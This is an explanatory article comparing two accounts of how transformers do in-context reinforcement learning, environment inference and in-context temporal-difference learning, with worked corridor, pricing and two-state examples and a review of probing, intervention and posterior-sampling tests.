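# In-context temporal-difference learning and environment inference: two accounts of how transformers make decisions

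## What are the two accounts of how a transformer decides?

A neural network does in-context reinforcement learning when it gets better at a reward task by using the experience in its input, with no change to its weights. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and the experience is a record of states, actions and rewards from the task. There are two main accounts of how the network does this. According to the first, it works out which environment it is in and then picks the action that suits that environment. According to the second, it estimates how much reward each state or action leads to by repeating a small correction, called a temporal-difference (TD) update, as the input passes through its layers. In this account, the network doesn't need a separate stage for identifying the environment.

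A grid task called Dark Room shows the phenomenon in a small setting. The agent moves around a 10 × 10 room, observes only its own coordinates, and collects a reward of 1 for every step it spends on a hidden goal square. An episode lasts 100 steps. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with 80 of the 100 squares as goals, then tested it on the other 20 with its weights frozen. Its input was a record of random behaviour in the new room. The random behaviour earned an average reward of 1.1, while the transformer, acting on these records, averaged 61.5. An agent that knew the goal would score a little over 90, since an average square lies about nine steps from the starting corner. When the record included a visit to the goal, the transformer walked straight there. Much of the shortfall probably comes from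 records that never reached the goal, since 100 random steps can easily miss one square in 100.

### States, values and the TD update

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a rule for rewards. The transition probabilities and rewards together make up the environment. A policy assigns each state a probability for every action. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a state onwards:

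v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s and follow the policy]

A Q-value, q(s, a), is the same sum with the first action fixed at a. Policy evaluation means estimating the values of a fixed policy, and control means choosing good actions. Bandits are the special case with a single state, where the agent only has to find the action with the highest expected reward.

An agent that lacks the transition probabilities cannot compute the expectation and has to estimate it from experience. TD(0), the simplest TD method, corrects its estimate after every single transition from a state s to a state s′ with reward r:

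δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

v(s) ← v(s) + αδ

Here δ is the TD error and α is a step size. For example, an agent starts on square 3 of a corridor with squares numbered 1 to 5. The goal is at one end. Reaching either end closes the episode, but only the goal end gives a reward of 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and the current estimates are v(4) = 0.5 and v(3) = 0. The agent steps from 3 to 4 and receives no reward. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so v(3) rises to 0.225. The estimate for square 3 has improved without a reward because the update used the estimate for square 4.

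When there are too many states to list in a table, a learner describes each state by a vector of features φ(s) and estimates its value as w·φ(s). TD(0) then adjusts the weight vector, w ← w + αδφ(s). *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) studies this linear form.

### The transformer and its two learning loops

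A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, each a vector of numbers. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, write the tokens as the columns of a matrix. In the Dark Room model, each column holds one transition, consisting of a state, action, next state and reward. One more column holds the query, which is the state for which the model must give an action, and has zeros in its remaining entries.

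Attention moves information between columns. For each pair of columns, it computes a weight from how well a projection of one matches a projection of the other. It then adds to each column a weighted sum of further projections. (The attention literature calls these projections queries, keys and values, which are unrelated to query states and value functions.) Standard transformers pass the weights through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and sum to one. Linear attention omits the softmax, which allows exact analysis. A small feed-forward network then processes each column separately.

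These two operations form a layer. Each adds its output to the column instead of overwriting it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. All later layers can use a quantity that one layer writes there. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. The number of layers, which is four in the Dark Room model, limits how many steps of computation can follow one another within a pass.

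Such a model learns in two ways. During pretraining, a training algorithm changes its weights over many tasks. Afterwards, the model learns in context, inside the forward pass, as the input fills with experience from one new task. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, call these in-weights and in-context learning. The two are easy to confuse because TD can occur in both. Wang, Blaser and colleagues use TD to train the transformer's weights, and the trained layers then perform TD updates on a separate vector, w, for the task in the context. Clearing the context erases w but doesn't change the transformer's weights.

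Pretraining takes three main forms. In algorithm distillation, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm learns each of many tasks from scratch, and the transformer then learns to predict each next action in the saved histories. Behaviour improves over each history, so the transformer must reproduce that improvement to predict accurately. This works only with a long enough context. Laskin and colleagues saw the first signs of in-context learning with a context of about one episode and needed two to four episodes for a nearly optimal learner.

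The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the model in the Dark Room case, learns to output the optimal action for a query state, given a record of interactions with the same task. The actions in that record may be entirely random. Training requires tasks whose optimal actions are already known, although Lee and colleagues found that action labels from another trained agent worked about as well.

Reinforcement pretraining does not use demonstrations. In RL², for example, a recurrent network learns to maximise its total reward over several consecutive episodes of a task. Wang, Blaser and colleagues classify their own training as reinforcement pretraining, although their transformer outputs value estimates rather than actions. Among other variants, *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) uses Q-values as training targets.

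Finding a recognisable algorithm inside a transformer is more informative if the model was pretrained by reinforcement learning, which prescribes no method, than if it learned to copy the histories of some algorithm. A model that learned by copying is not very surprising when its layers contain a version of the algorithm it copied.

### Both accounts on the corridor

Suppose the context holds two episodes from the corridor. One went 3 → 4 → 5 and ended with a reward of 1, and the other went 3 → 2 → 1 and ended with no reward. The query is square 3. Environment inference would work as follows.

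1. Begin with a prior. If the goal was on each side equally often in pretraining, left and right both have probability 1/2.
2. Weigh each possibility by how probable it makes the record. A reward on square 5 is impossible with the goal on the left, so the posterior gives the right-hand goal probability 1.
3. Hold this result as an activation in the residual stream.
4. Compute the best action from that activation and the query: step right.

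In-context TD has to update Q-values to choose actions. One suitable rule is SARSA, where the TD error is r + γq(s′, a′) − q(s, a) and a′ is the next action in the record.

1. Set every Q-value to zero.
2. In the first layer, compute the TD errors of all four transitions at once. Only the rewarded step from 4 to 5 has an error other than zero, and q(4, right) rises to 0.5.
3. In the second layer, repeat with the new estimates. Now q(4, right) rises to 0.75. The step from 3 to 4 has an error of 0.45, which lifts q(3, right) to 0.225.
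4. Compare the Q-values at the query. Right has 0.225 and left has 0: step right.

The second procedure never encodes the goal's position. Each layer passes information about the reward back by one transition, so a goal ten steps away would take about ten layers to affect the choice.

Each procedure has mathematics behind it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OMGPT*, a study of transformers for business decisions such as pricing and stock levels, write the ideal decision rule for a context H as

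a(H) = argminₐ ∫ ℓ(a, a*ₑ) P(e | H) de, with P(e | H) ∝ P(H | e) P(e)

where e is an environment, a*ₑ the best action in it and ℓ the loss used in pretraining. They prove that this rule minimises the expected pretraining loss. The choice of loss determines how the posterior turns into an action. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for discrete choices, leads to posterior sampling: draw an environment from the posterior and act optimally for it. Squared error leads to the posterior average of the best actions. For a slightly modified version of their model, Lee and colleagues prove that it acts exactly as posterior sampling does, on the assumption that it has fitted the pretraining distribution perfectly.

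For the temporal-difference account, Wang, Blaser and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, each layer of a linear-attention transformer performs one TD(0) update over all the transitions in the context, starting from w = 0. Their theorem covers only policy evaluation. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) gives a counterpart for softmax attention, and *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) constructs a transformer block that performs the SARSA update.

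The Bayesian theorems determine the output of an ideally trained model for every input, but many different computations could produce that output. The TD theorems describe the computation layer by layer and prove that suitable weights exist, but they leave open whether training finds those weights.

The two accounts often can't be told apart by watching the model act. If the context holds only the unrewarded run to the left, environment inference rules out a goal on the left, and the agent steps right. With TD estimates that start at zero, there is no error to learn from, so the agent has no preference. But pretraining might have set the starting estimates higher, say at 0.5 for every square and action. Two rounds of SARSA would then lower q(3, left) to 0.35 and leave q(3, right) at 0.5, so the agent would also step right.

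### What counts as an environment-inference stage

The claim that a transformer infers its environment therefore needs a definition in terms of activations. An environment-inference stage is an intermediate activation that encodes the environment and that the model uses to compute its action, so that changing the activation changes the action accordingly. These three conditions differ a good deal in strength.

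The activation must encode the transition probabilities and rewards of the task. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple decoder trained to read a quantity from activations. A successful probe proves little on its own, because the context already contains the evidence about the environment. A probe that recovers the goal in Dark Room may only be reading a copy of the one token that contains a reward.

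The action must also depend on the encoding, so that removing the encoding makes the choice worse. But deleting part of a network can do damage for many reasons, so the remaining condition matters most, which is that an intervention must shift the action as predicted. The experimenter replaces the activation with the one for a different environment and changes nothing else. The model should then act as that environment requires.

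In the corridor this would mean copying the activation from a run with the goal on the right into a run with the goal on the left, and checking that the agent turns round. Even if it did, the result would be ambiguous, because the copied activation might hold a finished decision to step right, or the Q-values for square 3. Dark Room allows a better experiment. Suppose there are two possible goals in the bottom row, at (4, 0) and (8, 0). From the corner (0, 0) both call for a step to the right, while from (6, 0) they call for opposite steps. An experimenter could record the activation when the goal is at (4, 0) and the query is the corner, then insert it into a run where the goal is at (8, 0) and the query is (6, 0). The agent should step left if the activation encodes the environment, and right if it stores the decision from the corner.

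A vector of Q-values for all the squares could still pass this intervention. But it would fail the first condition, because Q-values do not determine the environment. Environments with different transitions can have the same Q-values.

A trained transformer may fit neither account. It might find past transitions that resemble the query and repeat whatever action came before a reward, without computing a TD error or estimating the environment as a whole. There is some evidence that trained models don't fit the theory exactly. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and two variants of it on bandits for two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

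One property is that the model's action probabilities stay the same when the context changes without affecting the posterior, such as when past choices and their rewards are reordered. All three models violated it. The other is that the model's current action probabilities equal the average of its later ones over continuations it generates itself. Testing this property requires predicted rewards, which only the two variants produce, and both failed. The violations appeared even where the models performed almost as well as Thompson sampling, the classical posterior-sampling method for bandits. They persisted when Chen and colleagues designed the models to be insensitive to order.

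These failures are good evidence against exact posterior sampling in those models, but much weaker evidence about their internal stages. The tests examine only action probabilities, so a transformer with an inaccurate environment-inference stage would fail them too. The failures don't favour TD either, because a bandit has no later state whose value could feed back into an earlier one.

Both accounts can also be true of the same transformer. Lin and colleagues prove that transformers can approximate UCB-VI, a classical algorithm that estimates transition probabilities from counts, then computes values by repeated backward updates, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. A transformer that ran this algorithm would estimate its environment's dynamics and iterate on values in the same forward pass.

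## What is the evidence that transformers infer their environment?

The ideal decision rule that Wang and colleagues derived combines the posterior P(e | H) over environments, given the context H, with the best action a*ₑ in each environment for the current query. They looked for traces of both calculations inside OMGPT, their transformer for business decisions.

A small pricing problem shows how the two fit together. A seller sets a price a in each period and then observes demand, which is either 18 − 12a or 10 − 4a, plus random noise. Revenue is price times demand, so the best price is 0.75 in the first environment and 1.25 in the second. If both environments are equally probable at the start, the rule under squared error averages the two best prices and charges 1. At that price, expected demand is 6 in both environments, so sales don't reveal which one is real. The posterior stays at one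 half and the seller charges 1 forever, earning an average of 6 per period, while the best price would earn 6.75 in the first environment or 6.25 in the second.

Wang and colleagues prove that in some pricing problems the rule loses money at a steady rate like this, whatever the environment. The rule is optimal for predicting the best action from a given record, but it does not choose prices to make the record more informative. Their trained models did not get stuck in this way in any experiment, although in one set of pricing tasks their prices nearly matched the rule's. The proposed explanation is that small errors vary the price, and varied prices reveal the demand curve. If the errors shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of periods, total loss grows only as fast as √T. The proof assumes this error size, which was not measured. Still, a trained model may do well partly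 because it departs from the Bayesian ideal.

### Looking inside the pricing model

Similar prices don't show how a model computes them, so Wang and colleagues also ran internal tests. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on pricing tasks, half with a linear demand function and half with a square one. Each period starts with a vector X of market conditions. In the linear case, expected demand at price a is α·X − (β·X)a, where α and β are unknown parameter vectors of the environment. The price that maximizes expected revenue is then α·X / (2β·X).

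The first test used 500 histories of 100 periods each, half from each of the two types of demand. After every layer, the researchers took the activation in the column for the latest market conditions, X₁₀₀. They plotted these activations with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The two types overlapped at the input and after layer 1, but formed separate groups by layer 2.

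This column starts with only the present market conditions, so attention must have brought in the information about demand from earlier periods. Unless one type of demand is larger than the other, a single past period isn't enough to identify the type, because many values of α and β would fit it. So the model has probably combined evidence from several periods by layer 2.

The second test used linear probes, trained on histories from 1,024 environments and tested on histories from 256 more. The probes predicted the type of demand, its parameters, and the optimal price. The error for the type became small after layer 1, and the error for the parameters became small after about layer 7. The error for the price fell at a similar rate to the error for the parameters and also levelled off around layer 7, but the two diverged after layer 9. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was discarding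 details of demand that aren't needed to find the optimal price.

The parameters are the most interesting target because the model was pretrained only to output prices. Doubling both α and β doubles demand but leaves the best price unchanged, so the scale of demand can't be recovered from that price alone. A probe that recovers the scale is therefore evidence that the model stores more than its pricing decision. However, the researchers rescaled each error to lie between 0 and 1, so the curves show when each quantity becomes readable but not how accurately the probes recover it.

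The timing is also ambiguous. The demand parameters and the price become more readable together, whereas the parameters should become readable first if the model estimated demand before computing the price. The model might refine both in parallel, or it might work towards the price directly and leave the parameters partly readable because they correlate with it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. They did not alter the activations to see whether the price would change.

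Some models also had a second output, trained to predict demand. With fewer than ten past observations, it predicted linear demand better than ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear formula, probably because pretraining had supplied a useful prior. But the second output had its own training signal, so its success doesn't show that a model trained on prices alone estimates demand.

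The third test examined the other half of the rule, choosing an action once the environment is known. In a newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before learning the demand. In this version, unsold goods carried over, and the earlier history fully determined the context X in each period. Wang and colleagues pretrained a model on such histories, then replaced the last context with a random number between 0 and 10, which produced pairings of history and context unlike any in pretraining. Across 1,000 environments, the replacement changed most of the optimal orders at period 50. The model's orders became more scattered but still clustered around the new optimal orders.

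A model that only recalled memorised cases would probably have failed. The result is less informative about environment inference, because the experiment changed the query but not the environment. In the textbook version of the problem, the best order tops up the stock to a fixed target level. A model that had inferred only this target would pass without any other information about demand.

Another reason the pricing task can't separate the two accounts is that its market conditions don't depend on earlier prices, so there are no later values for TD to pass back.

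### Posterior sampling in theory

The theory of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer also starts from a posterior over environments. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as performing posterior sampling with an implicit posterior. The word "implicit" matters because Lee and colleagues proved a result only about which actions the model takes.

The reasoning is short. Every pretraining example pairs a context D and a query s with the optimal action in the task that produced them. Several tasks could have produced the same context, and the posterior gives their relative frequencies. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability for each action equals the frequency with which that action is the correct label:

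π(a | s, D) = Σₑ P(e | D) π*ₑ(a | s)

Here π*ₑ is the optimal policy in environment e. The right-hand side is also the probability that posterior sampling chooses a. If the goal in the corridor is on the right with probability 3/4, the ideal model steps right with probability 3/4.

The theory assumes that the transformer is flexible enough to represent this function, that pretraining data is unlimited, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. Real models meet none of these conditions exactly, so experiments are needed to find out how close they come.

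Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured this closeness on prediction tasks with known posteriors. In one task, every sequence used a new random one-to-one mapping from 20 inputs to 20 outputs. After k − 1 pairs, the correct prediction for the next input gives equal probability to each of the 21 − k unused outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings and training used only 100,000 sequences, so memorisation could not help. Another task used hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Every sequence came from a five-state model with new transition and emission probabilities.

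Transformers with about 2.7 million weights came very close to the exact answers. Their average total variation distance from those answers was 0.027 for new inputs in the mapping task and 0.018 for the hidden Markov models. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Networks of similar size without attention or recurrence did far worse.

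Small transformers can therefore learn nearly exact Bayesian predictions, at least for these tasks. But neither task requires much inference about an environment. In the mapping task, the model needs only to exclude outputs that have already appeared. In the other, each sequence begins with the transition and emission probabilities, so the model only has to track the current hidden state.

### Testing for exact posterior sampling

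Chen and colleagues put the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and its two variants to a stricter test. They count a model as a posterior sampler if some prior and some fixed decision rule K reproduce its action probabilities:

π(a | D) = ∫ K(a | θ) P(θ | D) dθ

In this formula, θ stands for the unknown reward parameters of a bandit, and K(a | θ) is the probability of choosing action a if θ were known. Thompson sampling is the case where K assigns probability 1 to the best action, or arm. The definition is broad and implies the two properties introduced earlier.

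The first is sufficient-statistic invariance. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that contains everything relevant to the posterior. Suppose the rewards of each arm a are normally distributed with unknown mean μₐ and known variance σ². The probability of a record is then proportional to

exp[Σₐ (μₐSₐ − μₐ²Nₐ/2) / σ²]

where Nₐ is the number of times the agent chose arm a and Sₐ is the total reward from it. The posterior depends on the record only through these counts and totals. Two rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 from one arm must therefore have the same effect as two rewards of 0.5. Chen and colleagues changed the records in two ways that preserve the counts and totals. They sorted the action–reward pairs by reward, or they replaced each arm's rewards with its average plus noise that sums to zero.

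The second is the martingale property, which concerns contexts that the model itself extends by m steps:

E[π(a | Dₙ₊ₘ) | Dₙ] = π(a | Dₙ)

This holds because π(a | D) is already an average over everything D doesn't determine. The imagined steps may raise or lower the probability, but they can't change it on average, because the model should already have included any average change in π(a | D).

The experiments covered Gaussian, Bernoulli and linear bandits. The Gaussian bandits had five arms with normally distributed rewards, the Bernoulli bandits had five arms with rewards of 0 or 1, and the linear bandits had ten arms whose mean rewards were determined by two unknown parameters. The models were small, with four layers, and were pretrained on at least 80,000 environments. At test time, their contexts ranged from 25 to 500 steps.

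| Model | What it learns to predict | Invariance tests | Martingale tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | the optimal action | failed all | not possible without reward predictions |
| DPT′ | the optimal action and its reward | failed all | failed all |
| GDPT | the next action and reward in a record of Thompson sampling | failed all | failed all but two, both in Bernoulli bandits |

The p-values for the original model, DPT, ranged from about 2 × 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which makes chance an implausible explanation for the violations. They don't measure the size of the violations, because each test compared 5,000 pairs of contexts, enough for even a small violation to produce a very low p-value. The test formula implies that, with five arms, a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰⁸ corresponds to an average shift of roughly a third of a standard deviation in the combination of arms where the shift is clearest. This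 is the standard deviation of the differences between paired action probabilities, so the shift could still be small in absolute terms.

The altered contexts were also unusual. A record of 500 steps with rewards in ascending order would almost never occur in pretraining, and the replacement noise had nearly twice the spread of the real noise in the Gaussian and linear bandits. Their rarity would not affect an exact posterior sampler, but a model with finite training might be close to Bayesian on ordinary contexts and much less so on these.

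The martingale failures of DPT′ are weaker evidence than those of GDPT, because DPT′ learns to predict the reward of the optimal action, which is a biased guide to the reward of an arbitrary one. Suppose arm 1 always pays 0.5, while arm 2 either always pays 0 or always pays 1, with equal probability. A perfect model chooses each arm half the time. When DPT′ simulates choosing arm 2, it predicts the reward as if arm 2 were optimal, so it always predicts 1. Its probability for arm 2 then rises to 1 in half of the continuations and stays at 1/2 in the rest, for an average of 3/4. Even a perfectly trained DPT′ would therefore fail the martingale test. GDPT doesn't have this problem because it learns rewards as they occur in ordinary records.

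GDPT failed both kinds of test in Gaussian bandits, even though its regret, the total reward lost relative to always choosing the best arm, closely followed that of Thompson sampling. After enough steps the best arm is usually obvious and many different rules will choose it, so good performance is weak evidence of posterior sampling.

Making DPT and DPT′ insensitive to order cured only the sorting failures. Both still failed the replacement tests, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests. (Order effects are awkward for in-context TD too, since in its basic form each layer sums over all transitions at once.)

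These results count against exact Bayesian behaviour, but a model can fail the tests and still infer its environment. For example, a model might estimate the mean reward of each arm, giving recent rewards more weight, and choose the arm with the highest estimate. The estimates describe the environment, and changing them would change the choice. But the model would violate sufficient-statistic invariance, because sorting the record changes the estimates. A model could also pass both tests without an environment-inference stage, because the tests examine only its outputs.

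### Changing beliefs inside small transformers

Better evidence about internal stages comes from experiments that change a model's activations. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the joint output of two simple random machines. Each machine has a hidden state and takes the other's output as its input. The best predictor tracks a belief about each machine, meaning the probability of each possible hidden state given the sequence so far. If the two beliefs start out independent, they remain so, and the transformer can store them separately. If one machine has three possible states and the other has six, storing the beliefs separately takes 7 numbers instead of the 17 needed to store them jointly.

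Linear probes recovered both beliefs from the residual stream with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one machine with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The transformer's next prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions. The method did not work for every pair of machines they tried.

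Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, traced how such a belief arises. They trained 45 transformers with only 4,051 weights each. The training sequences were made of groups of three randomly ordered symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects. Each symbol stood for a value, plus or minus, and each effect matched the cause with probability p. The groups came from three families, each with its own symbols and its own p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). When a group began with an effect, the model had to infer the cause to predict the remaining symbols.

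Bayes' rule adds evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of plus and minus. One positive effect contributes λ = log(p / (1 − p)), two contribute 2λ, and two conflicting effects cancel. The transformers did this calculation in two steps. Attention produced a direction in the residual stream that indicated whether the evidence favoured plus, favoured minus or was balanced. The final normalisation then strengthened this signal according to how many effects had appeared.

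Mohammadpour and Franke added units of evidence along this direction and measured the predictions for the cause and the other effect. If p = 0.8 and one effect is positive, the cause is positive with probability 0.80 and the other effect with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second unit of evidence should raise these to about 0.94 and 0.76. In the experiments, the two predictions moved together in the relation that Bayes' rule requires, although each unit changed the prediction for the cause slightly less than it should have. This suggests that the direction encodes a belief about the cause, because changing a stored answer to one of the two questions would not change the other answer in the right proportion.

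The same transformers also show that a belief can be inexact and still affect a model's predictions. Each model was never trained to predict one family's cause after both effects had appeared. The model still inferred that cause, but its log-odds for two agreeing effects fell short of 2λ. Changing this belief still changed the model's predictions. An inference stage with this flaw would fail a strict test for Bayesian behaviour, much as the bandit models did.

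The transformers in both studies predict symbols. They do not choose actions or receive rewards, so the results do not show that a reward-seeking model uses a belief in this way. They also infer something narrower than an environment, because the rules of the two machines and the values of p stay fixed throughout training and only the hidden states and causes vary. An unknown environment is formally a hidden state that never changes, so a similar mechanism could in principle represent it.

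The pricing model would be a good place to test whether a transformer infers its environment. An experimenter could take the activations that carry α and β in one history and insert them into another with different market conditions. If the model infers its environment, it should charge the price that is best for the first history's demand curve under the second history's conditions. That price would generally differ from the best price in either history.

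## How can one forward pass carry out temporal-difference learning?

The case for environment inference rests mostly on tests of trained models, while the temporal-difference account starts with a transformer in which Wang, Blaser and colleagues set every weight by hand. Each number in its forward pass therefore has a known meaning. The transformer's task is policy evaluation. Its context holds n transitions collected under a fixed policy, and it must output the value of the query state.

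### The prompt, the mask and the weights

The input is a matrix with one column per transition. If transition i leads from a state with features φᵢ to a state with features φᵢ′ and gives the reward Rᵢ, its column contains φᵢ, γφᵢ′ and Rᵢ, from top to bottom. With d features per state, a column has 2d + 1 entries. A final column holds the query state's features, φ_q, with zeros underneath. The original theorem uses the last state of the trajectory as the query, but any state works, and *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the construction for an arbitrary query state.

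Each layer updates the whole matrix Z:

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

The product ZᵀQZ contains an attention score for every pair of columns, and P selects what one column passes to another. The fixed mask M is an identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero, which prevents the query column from passing anything on.

The weight matrix P has a 1 in its bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere, so attention takes information only from the last row and writes only to that row. The weight matrix Q is zero except in its first d rows, which contain −Cᵀ in the first d columns and Cᵀ in the next d. C can be any d × d matrix and may differ between layers. The transformer's output is the bottom-right entry of the final matrix with its sign reversed.

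Theorem 1 says that after l layers the bottom-right entry equals −w_l·φ_q, where w₀ = 0 and

w_{l+1} = w_l + (1/n) C Σᵢ δᵢφᵢ, with δᵢ = Rᵢ + γw_l·φᵢ′ − w_l·φᵢ

This is a batch version of TD(0) because each layer computes all n TD errors from the same w and then applies their average correction. If C is a multiple of the identity matrix, it acts as a step size. Other choices of C rescale or mix the components of the correction, a technique called preconditioning.

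### Why each layer performs a TD update

P leaves the first 2d rows untouched, so the states in the context stay the same from the first layer to the last. Only the bottom row changes. With the matrix Q above, the score that determines how much column j contributes to column i is

(Cφⱼ)·(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

Let yᵢ be the bottom entry of column i. Attention multiplies each score by the bottom entry of the contributing column and averages over the context:

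yᵢ ← yᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ (Cφⱼ)·(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

The factor γφᵢ′ − φᵢ is the same for every j, so it can move outside the sum. What remains inside is a vector that all columns share:

Δw = (1/n) C Σⱼ yⱼφⱼ

yᵢ ← yᵢ + Δw·(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

The rest is an induction over layers. Before the first layer, yᵢ is the reward Rᵢ, which is also the TD error because w = 0 gives every state a value of zero. Now suppose that before some layer, every yᵢ in the context is the TD error under the current w. Then Δw is the batch TD correction. Changing the weights from w to w + Δw changes the TD error of transition i by γΔw·φᵢ′ − Δw·φᵢ, which is the amount the layer adds to yᵢ. Each yᵢ in the context is therefore the TD error under the new weights, and the next layer can repeat the operation.

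The same formula applies to the query column. It has no reward and zeros in place of the next state, so it looks like a transition that ends the episode with no reward. Its TD error is 0 + 0 − w·φ_q, the negative of the estimated value, which is why the output's sign must be reversed. The mask is needed because the layer would otherwise use the query column as if it were an observed transition and pull the query state's value towards zero.

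The weight vector w appears in the proof, but the network contains only its effects on the bottom row. One could still recover w by querying the network for the values of d states with linearly independent features and solving for w. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) instead constructs a two-layer transformer that explicitly outputs an updated weight vector for Q-learning, a control method.

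The network keeps all n transitions, each with its current TD error, and reuses them all at every layer. No column ever contains a summary of the task's transition probabilities or rewards. By the definition used so far, this transformer has no environment-inference stage.

The construction relies on attention multiplying entries from different columns. Each layer multiplies a TD error by the features of the state where it arose and by the features of the column that receives it. Wang, Blaser and colleagues point out that a recurrent network with linear activations cannot do this. However many layers it has, its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weighted sum cannot form a TD error from value-function weights that depend on the context.

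They also checked the algebra numerically by running the constructed transformer and a separate TD calculation on 30 random prompts. After 40 layers, the two differed by only about 10⁻¹⁰, which they attribute to rounding.

### A two-state example

Consider two states, A and B, with γ = 0.5. Their features are one-hot, meaning that each state has its own entry, which is 1 for that state and 0 for the other. A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), so w is simply a table of the two values. The agent moves from A to B and gets no reward, then moves from B to A and gets a reward of 1. The query is A. The prompt looks like this:

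| Row | A → B | B → A | Query A |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, entry for A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| φ, entry for B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| γφ′, entry for A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| γφ′, entry for B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let C = 2I, where I is the identity matrix. By the score formula, each transition has a score of −2 with itself and 1 with the other transition. Each layer divides by n = 2, so it removes each TD error from its own column and adds half of it to the other. The query column has a score of −2 with the transition out of A and 0 with the transition out of B, so each layer subtracts the current error of A → B from the query column's bottom entry.

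| After layer | TD error of A → B | TD error of B → A | Query entry | v(A) | v(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | −0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

The first layer uses the reward to raise v(B) to 1. Moving from A to B now leads to a state with some value, so that transition has a TD error of 0.5 × 1 − 0 = 0.5. The second layer adds this to v(A). A's higher value then gives the transition from B to A an error of 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.25, which the third layer adds to v(B). The fourth layer raises v(A) again, by 0.125. (The network outputs only v(A) here. To get v(B) from it, one would run the same context with B as the query.)

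The exact values satisfy v(A) = 0.5v(B) and v(B) = 1 + 0.5v(A), so v(A) = 2/3 and v(B) = 4/3. Each layer halves the remaining distance to these values, so after four layers one sixteenth of the original distance is left.

C = 2I suits this particular record. Each state begins one of the two transitions, so averaging over the context halves its correction, and the factor of 2 restores it. With C = I the first layer would raise v(B) only to 0.5, and with C = 4I the values would swing ever more widely.

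C is part of the network's weights, so it stays the same regardless of how often each state appears in a new record. If ten states each began a tenth of the transitions, then with C = 2I each layer would change a state's value estimate by only a fifth of that state's average TD error. The transformer would still perform TD updates exactly as the theorem says, but it would need more layers to reach a good estimate.

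### How far a reward can travel in one layer

In the example, the reward reached v(B) in the first layer and v(A) in the second. With one-hot features, a layer changes a state's value only through transitions that begin there, and the only state values that affect the TD errors of those transitions are those of that state and its immediate successors. Information about a reward therefore moves back one transition per layer, as it did in the corridor.

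An exact formula for this appears in Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They use updates that correct for how often each state occurs, as C = 2I happened to do above. After l updates, the vector of estimated values is

v_l = r̂ + γP̂r̂ + (γP̂)²r̂ + … + (γP̂)^(l−1) r̂

Here r̂ contains the average reward observed after each state, and P̂ contains the fraction of times each state followed another in the record. The formula adds the expected discounted rewards of only the next l steps. For state A after four layers, it gives 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.125 = 0.625, as in the table.

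After l layers, the part left out is at most γ^l times the largest absolute value. With γ = 0.5, this bound is about 6% after four layers. With γ = 0.9, it is 21% after 15 layers and takes 44 layers to fall below 1%. As the number of layers grows, the estimates approach the values of an environment with transition probabilities P̂ and rewards r̂, so it is impossible to tell from the final values alone whether they came from TD or from a method that fits such a model.

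A single layer does not use the value estimate of one state to update another, because it starts from w = 0 and so only averages the observed rewards, each multiplied by the features of the state where it occurred. Wang, Blaser and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can compute this average without the second block of Q, which uses the next state. A transformer needs at least two layers before its output reflects TD's distinctive feature, the use of one estimate to improve another.

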